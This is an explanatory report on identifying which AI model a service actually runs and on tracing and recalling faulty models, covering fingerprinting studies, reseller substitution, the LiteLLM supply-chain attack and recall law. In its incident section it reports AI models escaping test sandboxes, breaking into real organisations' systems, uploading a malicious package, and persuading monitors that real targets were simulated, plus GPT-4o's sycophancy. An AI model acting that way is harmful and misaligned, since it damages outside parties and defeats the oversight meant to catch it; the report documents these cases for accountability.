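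Later researchers used simpler questions to identify models. Language models are bad at choosing random numbers, and each has its own biases. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for coin tosses, random numbers and short strings of digits. Their program, IRIS, turns each answer into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit appears. IRIS identified the right one of six sizes of the Qwen3 model 62% of the time from one answer and 95% of the time from 48. Among 17 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, accuracy rose from 68% with one answer to 98% with 32. Single coin tosses contain so little information that 48 were not enough for a reliable result.

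*One Token Is Enough* (2026) limited each answer to one token, which is a word or part of a word. The study covered 165 models with about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35. The equal error rate, which is the rate of both false alarms and misses when the threshold is set to make them equal, was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 requests.

A classifier can only name models in its library. If Supplier D trained its own translation model, a simple classifier would name the known model that matched it best. IRIS can instead report that the model is unknown when nothing in its library matches well.

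### Whether it is the version claimed

Suppose the supplier admits to using Model A but says it runs version 1, which doesn't have the fault. To check this, the hospital needs a trusted copy of version 1 to compare against, either from downloaded weights or from the developer's service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the service and the trusted copy produce every possible answer with the same probability. The test works like this:

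1. Send the same prompts to both, several times each, because a model can give a different answer every time.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, character by character, and count the positions that match.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers:

```
distance = average match within the trusted set
         + average match within the service's set
         − 2 × average match between the two sets
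```

4. Shuffle all the answers, deal them into two random sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to see how large a distance chance alone can produce.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If answers match at 40% of positions within each set but 35% between the sets, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.35), or 0.10. If the service runs the trusted model, the three averages should be nearly equal and the distance close to zero.

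The 95% cut-off means that the test will wrongly flag about 5% of honest services. An investigator can choose a stricter cut-off, but the test will then miss more real differences unless they also collect more answers. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models, meaning that it typically detected them about three-quarters of the time. It always detected a swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected the change from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time. If the test finds no difference, the models may still differ in a way the sample was too small to reveal.

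In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, they flagged 11 services. A flagged service might have swapped the model, but it might also have just compressed Meta's weights or changed a setting. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed, though the researchers say they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

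*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to detect compressed and retrained versions too. For each prompt, the investigator needs only one answer from the service, plus a set of answers from a trusted copy of the model, usually 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The investigator scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy and finds where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

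### Hidden instructions

Both of these tests can go wrong when the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each of five small models with itself after adding a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" or a longer customer-service prompt. The weights stayed the same in all 15 comparisons, so every flag was a false alarm.

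| Test | False alarms out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 10 (67%) |
| Rank-based test | 8 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted for this comparison | 3 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |

The single space alone made Model Equality Testing flag three of the five models. Five models are too few for precise percentages, but the problem is common in practice. Of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% had token counts that did not match the model's official format, and some of those had hidden prompts. An embedded model will usually have a system prompt as well, because it needs instructions for its task, such as drafting letters for the hospital.

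AgentProv avoids much of this trouble by ignoring the wording. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one the model picks. With 1,000 requests (20 such choices, each repeated 50 times), it distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. But the method works only if the investigator can offer the model tools.

AgentProv found no difference in seven of nine real services, while the rank-based test found no difference in two and Model Equality Testing found no difference in one. The providers don't disclose what they run, so outsiders can't tell which test was right.

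### When only some answers come from another model

A service may send some requests to one model and the rest to another. GitHub Copilot does this openly, but a provider can also do it secretly to save money. Most of the answers then come from the advertised model, and only a few contain any evidence of the substitution.

Suppose the other model handles a tenth of requests, and half of its answers contain something the claimed model would never produce. Each request then has a 5% chance of exposing it, so the investigator needs about 60 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. If the two models' outputs are so similar that no single answer is conclusive, the investigator has to look for a small shift in the averages, which takes many more requests. Halving the other model's share of requests then roughly quadruples the number needed.

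*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. The test uses a trusted copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is, adjusts for the provider's randomness setting, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution when a tenth of 200 answers came from another model.

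| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, came from its developer and gave longer answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of 400 requests were swapped. This is a serious weakness for someone tracing a fault in one version, because they most need to rule out the neighbouring version. The two older tests did worse, and neither detected a 10% swap in the short answers with 200 requests after Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

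IRIS can also estimate how much of the traffic someone has diverted. When 30% of 80 requests were swapped, it detected the swap 85% of the time on average, and its estimates of the swapped share were typically within about four percentage points of the true figure. That average detection rate covers 218 pairs of models and excludes another 54 that Zhang, Zhang and Qin had set aside as too hard to separate, many of them pairs of closely related models.

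### Resellers that supply a different model

Some resellers sell access to models such as GPT-5 more cheaply than the developer, or in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers.

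Eleven of the 24 offerings (46%) failed the LLMmap test. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers that most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

The researchers also set up six services of their own, three that served the model they claimed to and three that served a substitute, to see how often the tests were wrong. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the samples from the claimed models and missed 5% of those from substitutes. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These error rates make it unlikely that most of the 11 failures were false alarms, although a reseller's hidden prompts could have caused some of them.

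Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test at all three resellers, yet it scored only about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. A hospital using one of these resellers could therefore identify the model correctly and still be wrong about how it behaves.

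The 46% is weak evidence about resellers in general, because the sample came from only three of them. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a study by the vendor BazaarLink, reports signs of substitution at 10 of 171 services over two weeks in April, and repeated signs at only 2 of 149. A vendor's figures deserve some suspicion, but the gap suggests that the share of dishonest services an investigator finds depends heavily on which services they test.

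### Whether one model descends from another

When a model's declared ancestry is missing or doubtful, an investigator can look for traces of the parent in the model's behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena wrote *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) partly to help organisations trace the descendants of a faulty base model.

In this test of whether one model was derived from another, an investigator gives both models the same short, random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The prompts have to be hard to continue, so "To be or not to" is useless because almost any model will add "be". The investigator then compares the suspected descendant with control models, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. The investigator concludes that the two models are related only if the descendant agrees significantly more often with the suspected parent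 than with any control. The test also corrects for the number of comparisons, since each one adds a chance of a false positive.

For example, if Supplier D's model gives the same token as Model A on 610 of 1,000 prompts, but matches no control on more than 380, it is probably a relative of Model A. If it matches one of the controls on 600, the result is not evidence that it is related to Model A.

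On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger ones behind many commercial products. The test can also wrongly report that two medical models are related because they were trained on similar data. If a control model descends from the same parent without the tester knowing, it raises the threshold for detection and can hide a real relationship.

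Agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore first finds a model's family, then works out which models in it descend from which. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a method called MoTHer can recover the direction of descent, but only with access to the weights. The direction matters if the fault first appeared in Model C, because Model A may then be safe.

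An investigator who has the weight files of two models can compare them directly. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) first remove a pattern that the models' kind of training produces whether or not they are related, then compare what is left, layer by layer. In their benchmarks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even after further training, compression or the removal of some weights. They also correctly sorted ten public Llama-2 models into three relatives and seven non-relatives, though that is a small test. The method needs two models with compatible structures, but it would suit a hospital that finds an unlabelled model file on its server.

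### Compression, further training and imitation

A test for the exact version of a model is too sensitive for some searches. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of the same open-weight model and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, because of compression and differences in the software that ran the model. Model Equality Testing can often detect further training as brief as a single pass through 1,000 examples. An investigator searching for copies with a particular fault would miss many of them by ruling out every copy that wasn't identical to the original.

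Tests for ancestry tolerate more change, but it is hard to predict how much. Wang and colleagues studied the Hermes models, which their developer made by giving three different base models the same extra training. Each Hermes model's choice of tools remained closer to that of its own base than to those of the other Hermes models. But a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as they were from each other.

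A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs but inherits none of that model's weights, so Thakur and Khoury's method correctly treats the two as unrelated. The fault may still have passed between them, for instance if the new model learned to program from insecure code that Model A had written. Behaviour can reveal this kind of connection. Wang and colleagues found that models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 chose similar tools even when they started from different base models. The hospital might therefore need to check both weights and behaviour, and then test for the fault.

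Someone can also train one model to pass as another. Wang and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choices. It passed on the questions it had practised but failed on new ones, so investigators should keep some of their questions secret.

### How far to trust a positive result

Suppose 1,000 services might be running a faulty model, and 20 of them are. An investigator has a test that flags 95% of the services that run the model (its sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate).

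| | Runs the faulty model | Doesn't run it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged services, or 28%, are running the model. The test is quite accurate, but services that don't run the model outnumber those that do by 49 to 1, so a small false-alarm rate produces most of the flags. At the 67% false-alarm rate that Model Equality Testing had when system prompts were changed, the test would flag about 650 services that don't run the model.

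Testing the 68 again with an equally good test would leave about 18 true cases and two or three false ones, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If a hidden system prompt caused a false alarm, the same test will probably repeat it, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as the choice of tools.

Better records would also help. If supplier lists had narrowed the search to 100 services, including all 20 faulty ones, the same test would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag only 4 others.

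A negative result is more reassuring, because only one of the 932 unflagged services has the fault. In an emergency, the hospital could switch off all 68 flagged services while it investigated and leave the others running, including the faulty one that the test missed.

### Places nobody thought to test

The investigator in this example began with a list of 1,000 services. A fingerprinting test can confirm or rule out a suspected location, but it can't produce the list, because the tester needs an address to send questions to or a file to examine. More money for testing would not solve this, since the requests are already cheap. The hospital would miss a model on a forgotten test server or in a chatbot on an employee's private phone, because it would never have sent questions to either.

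Even an investigator who knows where a model is embedded may not be able to send it the prompts needed to identify it. Most of these experiments sent prompts directly to a model. The letter drafter might accept only a doctor's notes and return only a letter, so a request for random digits could produce a letter to a patient instead of the digits.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that tests on a model's text output need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions. It proposes running models on processors with a protected area that can certify which model is inside, with a modest loss of speed. A customer could then check the certificate instead of guessing the model from its answers, but only at suppliers that had agreed to install the hardware.

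## Incident reports: tracing a faulty model to everyone who uses it

An identification test can confirm that one service runs a faulty model, but in an emergency someone has to reach every institution that uses it. Suppose the developer of Model A learns on a Friday evening that version 2 has a dangerous fault. Tracing version 2 to everyone who uses it takes six steps, and no single organisation holds the records for every step.

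| Step | Record needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish which model and versions have the fault | Release history and file hashes | The developer |
| Find the deployments | Account lists, customer lists, inventories and scans | The provider for direct customers, each supplier for its own customers, each institution for its own computers |
| Notify the owners | A named contact for each deployment | The institution; the provider may have only the address on the account |
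| Stop or replace the model | Account keys, settings and file locations | The provider for a hosted model; whoever runs the copy for downloaded weights |
| Find the outputs and decisions already affected | Logs of which version handled each request, and the saved results | The institution or its supplier, sometimes the provider |
| Confirm removal | Later request logs, or a second scan | Whoever stopped the model, though an outsider's check is better evidence |

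A provider can stop a hosted model before finding out who uses it, and may have to if the fault is serious enough.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

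OpenAI therefore had the old version back in place about four days after the new one had reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company did not have to locate any of them. It also had an older version that worked. If that version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to choose between offering a faulty model and offering none.

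OpenAI knew which version was at fault, but its customers had much less information. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name, and admitted that it had not proactively announced this one. As with DeepSeek's updates, an inventory entry for "GPT-4o" would not have shown the change. An institution could still have used the dates to flag conversations from that weekend, any of which might have involved the sycophantic version.

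The rollback did nothing about advice people had already received. OpenAI explained how it would test future updates but did not mention contacting anyone who had talked to the faulty version. Contacting them may be impractical for a chatbot, because only the user knows whether they acted on the advice. A hospital that had used the model to draft letters, however, would have a list of patients to check.

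### What breaks when a model disappears

Providers regularly retire old models, and any program that still calls one after its shutdown date gets an error. These retirements are the best evidence of what would happen to dependent products if a provider suddenly withdrew a faulty model.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but a preview model may get only two weeks. The company emails customers who are actively using the model. It can retire a model sooner for safety reasons, with as much notice as is "reasonably possible".

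Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and found 3,933 candidates involving models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample by hand, and Kim adjusted the estimates for the many matches that were not real migrations. Kim estimates that 82% of the real migrations came after the shutdown date. Of these late migrations, only 9% came in the first week and 55% within three months.

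The checkers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no reported breakage, so 82% is not the share of products that broke. Most of the remaining migrations tidied up lists of models. Some of the programs were probably not in use, and the study could not count private code or projects that nobody ever fixed, so the true damage could be larger or smaller.

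Programmers migrated on time much more often when they had longer to prepare. About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, compared with 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Assistants API was a way of building on models, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which probably encouraged people to plan. In an emergency, programmers might get only hours of notice, so most products would very likely stop working before anyone had prepared a replacement.

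Some warnings never reached the right person, because a provider emails the account that created the key, and that account sometimes belonged to a contractor. Several programmers learned of the retirement from an error message. Kim suggests putting warnings in the model's responses and in software logs, so that they reach the running program. This would also help in an emergency, because the provider could send a warning to a deployment without knowing who owned it, although somebody would still have to read the log.

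In 94% of the migrations, programmers had to edit the source code because someone had written the model's name directly into it. In about a quarter, the name appeared in at least three files. Most fixes were small. A program that only sent prompts to the model typically needed six new lines, but one built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, since its owner had lost the customised version too. An institution deciding which products to restore first would want to know which ones use fine-tuned models.

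Experience did not seem to help institutions migrate on time. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements, and 73% of their migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, though this is a small sample.

More worryingly, some products hid the failure. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the program caught the error and carried on, for instance by returning an empty result or an apologetic message. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. So if a provider switched off a faulty model, a hospital would have to check that each affected product had stopped or was producing real answers. Sheffield's screening program showed how long believable wrong results can go unnoticed.

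A published shutdown date also doesn't conclusively prove that a model is no longer in use. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after it shuts down for everyone else. Anyone confirming a removal would need to ask the provider about those arrangements.

### Finding users without a customer list

Log4j had already shown how hard it is to find the users of software that anyone can download. The same problem arose in March 2026, when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. The models were not faulty, but LiteLLM's developers had to warn users without knowing who they were, as the developer of a faulty open-weight model would have to.

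The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that researchers have also tested as a tool for making SBOMs. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Both versions copied passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them and sent the copies to the attackers.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were easy to identify. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) named them as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and listed hashes of earlier releases that its staff had checked. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified an exact older version. People whose software was set to install the latest version were at risk, and many of them had never chosen LiteLLM because another package had brought it in. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them had no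 version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases.

Even the length of the exposure was uncertain. LiteLLM said the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and the downloads at more than 119,000. PyPI ran the servers, so its account is probably more accurate. An institution that searched only the first 40 minutes of its records could have missed more than half of the downloads. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check a window of more than five hours.

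Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. Many companies use automated systems that set up a temporary machine, download every package a program needs, build and test the program, and then delete the machine. One company could do this hundreds of times a day. After the machine was deleted, a scan of the company's disks would find nothing, and an SBOM made the next day would list a clean version of LiteLLM. The evidence was in the build logs, so LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that searched them for the two version numbers.

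The public warning was also disrupted. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, describes what happened in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts. A user relying on that page could have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. An institution needs a second way to hear from its suppliers, because an attacker who can tamper with a product may also control the account used to announce its faults.

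The most complete list of victims seems to have come from the stolen data itself. In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of that data, containing 433,909 files. It linked part of the archive to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build systems. The second figure may actually be a count of files, since it nearly matches the number in the archive.

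These totals appear in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry dates from August, nearly five months after the March attack, which was much too late to warn anyone whose keys the attackers had taken. Such a database is still useful for studying how often incidents happen.

Some victims had not finished cleaning up by then. TechRadar reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them. The organisation may have replaced the keys it knew about and missed others. An outsider could show that the replacement was incomplete by trying a key, which is a much stronger check than asking the owner.

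The developer of an open-weight model could do even less about a fault. If someone found a dangerous one in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a current open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the company could publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old file. That would stop some new copies from spreading, but Moonshot could not withdraw the copies people already had or switch off services that other companies ran on them.

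Searching for the original file's hash would not find compressed or further trained versions of the model. The warning would also have to reach customers of products built on the model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, and those customers may never have heard of Kimi.

### Searching old records for harm

Institutions also have to find out what a model did before anyone noticed the fault. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic decided to check whether Claude had done anything similar in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up sometimes gave it access.

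Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a quick search. Staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. They notified the organisations on Monday. The two they reached had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published the report on 30 July.

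In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic staff found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The three incidents found in July dated back only to April, so the first search had also given the wrong starting date. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

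Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is fairly good evidence that no serious case remains in those records, because the initial scan looked for physical traces of a connection, which do not depend on how the model explained itself. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because Claude had persuaded them, too, that the systems it was attacking were simulated. But Claude did the second review, and it might overlook the same things that other Claude models do.

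One incident affected people who had no connection with the test. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic learned what Claude had uploaded by finding the test run, but tracing the package required finding out who had installed it, as with LiteLLM.

Anthropic could do all this because it had kept detailed records of its own tests. Few institutions that use an embedded model will have such records. If the letter drafter's supplier had kept no log of model versions, the hospital group would have to check every letter from the period.

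### What medical device recalls can locate

Medical device manufacturers already have a routine for tracing faulty products, some of which contain AI. This routine is probably the closest working system to what an AI recall would need.

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes how medical device recalls work in the United States. A manufacturer that removes or corrects a device to reduce a health risk must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days of starting. It then uses its distribution records to notify the hospitals, shops or patients that have the device. For many recalls, it also contacts recipients to check whether they got the notice and acted on it, a step called an "effectiveness check". The FDA asks for regular reports on how many customers the manufacturer notified, how many did and didn't reply, and how many devices came back.

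These reports would let the FDA estimate how complete each recall was, which nobody could do for LiteLLM. The FDA can also call or visit hospitals to check. But its officials told GAO that they often lack the staff to read the reports or visit in person, because they give priority to the most dangerous recalls and to the early stages of recalls. The agency also cannot legally make a manufacturer follow its advice on running a voluntary recall. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, and the FDA has not ordered a recall since 1992.

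Each medical device is supposed to carry a unique device identifier (UDI), a code that a hospital can scan and match to a recall notice. In principle, a hospital that scanned the code whenever it received, moved or used a device would have a record of where each one was used. Most manufacturers now print the codes, but hospitals do not scan them consistently, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #4*.

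*UDIs in recalls and beyond*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, describes hospitals that give products their own numbers instead of using the official code, the UDI, so a search for the UDI finds nothing. The Air Force had the same trouble in the 1990s with units that reported systems by nickname. Hospitals have to record the UDI in a patient's file only for implants. Strain (2021) reported in HealthCare Business News that only 18% of device recalls in 2020 included the UDI, though the share may well have risen since.

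*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 medical devices that use AI to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device being cleared for sale. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls and about 935,000 units. The records do not show how many of these errors came from the AI rather than another part of the device, such as a faulty sensor.

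At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. GAO found a similar share for devices of all kinds, with 62% of 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 still ongoing. These figures count recalls, not missing devices, so a recall that located 9,990 of 10,000 devices and one that located 2,000 could both appear as ongoing. A recall can stay open because devices are missing, because the manufacturer is still preparing a repair, or because it hasn't sent in the final paperwork. Most of the ongoing recalls in GAO's figures had also started in the last two years of the period.

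Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. This could be an important gap for AI, because a manufacturer may fix a faulty model by sending a replacement over the internet.

Another limit of the device system is that recalls and UDIs apply to a manufacturer's product, not to the model inside it. If three manufacturers built the same faulty model into a scanner, a heart monitor and a reporting program, there would have to be three recalls. The second and third would start only after those manufacturers heard about the fault or found it themselves. The FDA could speed this up if it kept a record of the model inside each device.

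### Who has to warn whom

Laws on AI incidents mostly require reports to a regulator. They do much less to ensure that a warning from the model's developer is passed through its suppliers to the final user.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest for high-risk systems. If a supplier has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, disable or recall the system and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the institutions using it. The supplier must also report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. An institution that discovers a serious incident must tell the supplier immediately. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, among others.

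The developer of the underlying model must instead give companies that build on it up-to-date documentation. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from this unless the model poses a systemic risk. If a model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", its developer must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither duty requires the developer to send an urgent warning to everyone downstream. The hospital's letter drafter would probably not count as high-risk, so a fault in Model A might never trigger the product maker's duties either.

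The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to tell affected users, as well as the authorities, about actively exploited flaws. This would cover a secret phrase that an attacker had planted in a software product's model, if somebody was already using the phrase, but not a model that merely gave bad advice.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers events such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, so a tendency to write insecure code would rarely qualify. The law does not require developers to notify their customers, and the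 public cannot obtain the reports through a public records request.

For most embedded models, the duty to pass on a warning depends on contracts. A hospital could require its supplier to forward any safety notice about a model in the supplier's product within 24 hours, and to put the same clause in contracts with its own suppliers. The hospital needs that second requirement because it has no contract with the company at the far end of the supply chain.

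### How far a warning would travel

An example with invented numbers shows where notices would get lost. Suppose a faulty model has 1,000 deployments. The provider hosts 500 for direct customers and has a working contact for all of them. Another 300 use the hosted model through a chain of two suppliers. If each supplier passes on 90% of the notices it should, notices would reach 243 of these deployments (300 × 0.9 × 0.9). The last 200 run downloaded weights, and the developer can trace only 20 of them.

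| How the model reaches the user | Deployments | Reached by a notice | Provider can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the provider | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Through two suppliers | 300 | 243 | 300 |
| As downloaded weights | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 763 | 800 |

The notice reaches 763 deployments, or about 76%. A third supplier with the same record would reduce the 243 to about 219. Real losses would probably be more uneven, because a supplier that overlooked the notice would leave all its customers uninformed, while one that handled it properly might reach nearly all of them.

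People who receive a notice may not act on it. Kim's programmers often had months of warning and still moved late. If a fifth of the 763 recipients did nothing in the first week, about 150 of those deployments would still be running the faulty model.

The provider can avoid this problem for hosted models by switching off all 800 without locating them. This would cause sudden outages, including at the 57 deployments behind the suppliers that had received no warning. Losing some deployments, such as a tool that summarises meetings, might be harmless. Others might help a hospital decide which patients to see first, and stopping them without a replacement could do more harm than the fault. The provider usually can't tell which deployments are critical because it sees only the suppliers' accounts. With a record of what each deployment was for, it could switch off most of them at once and give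 the critical ones an hour to prepare.

Better suppliers would make little difference to the total that stops. Even if both suppliers forwarded every notice, the number reached would rise only from 763 to 820. The same number would stop if the provider switched off its 800 and all 20 traceable owners of downloaded copies deleted theirs. The other 180 copies would keep running until their owners heard about the fault some other way.
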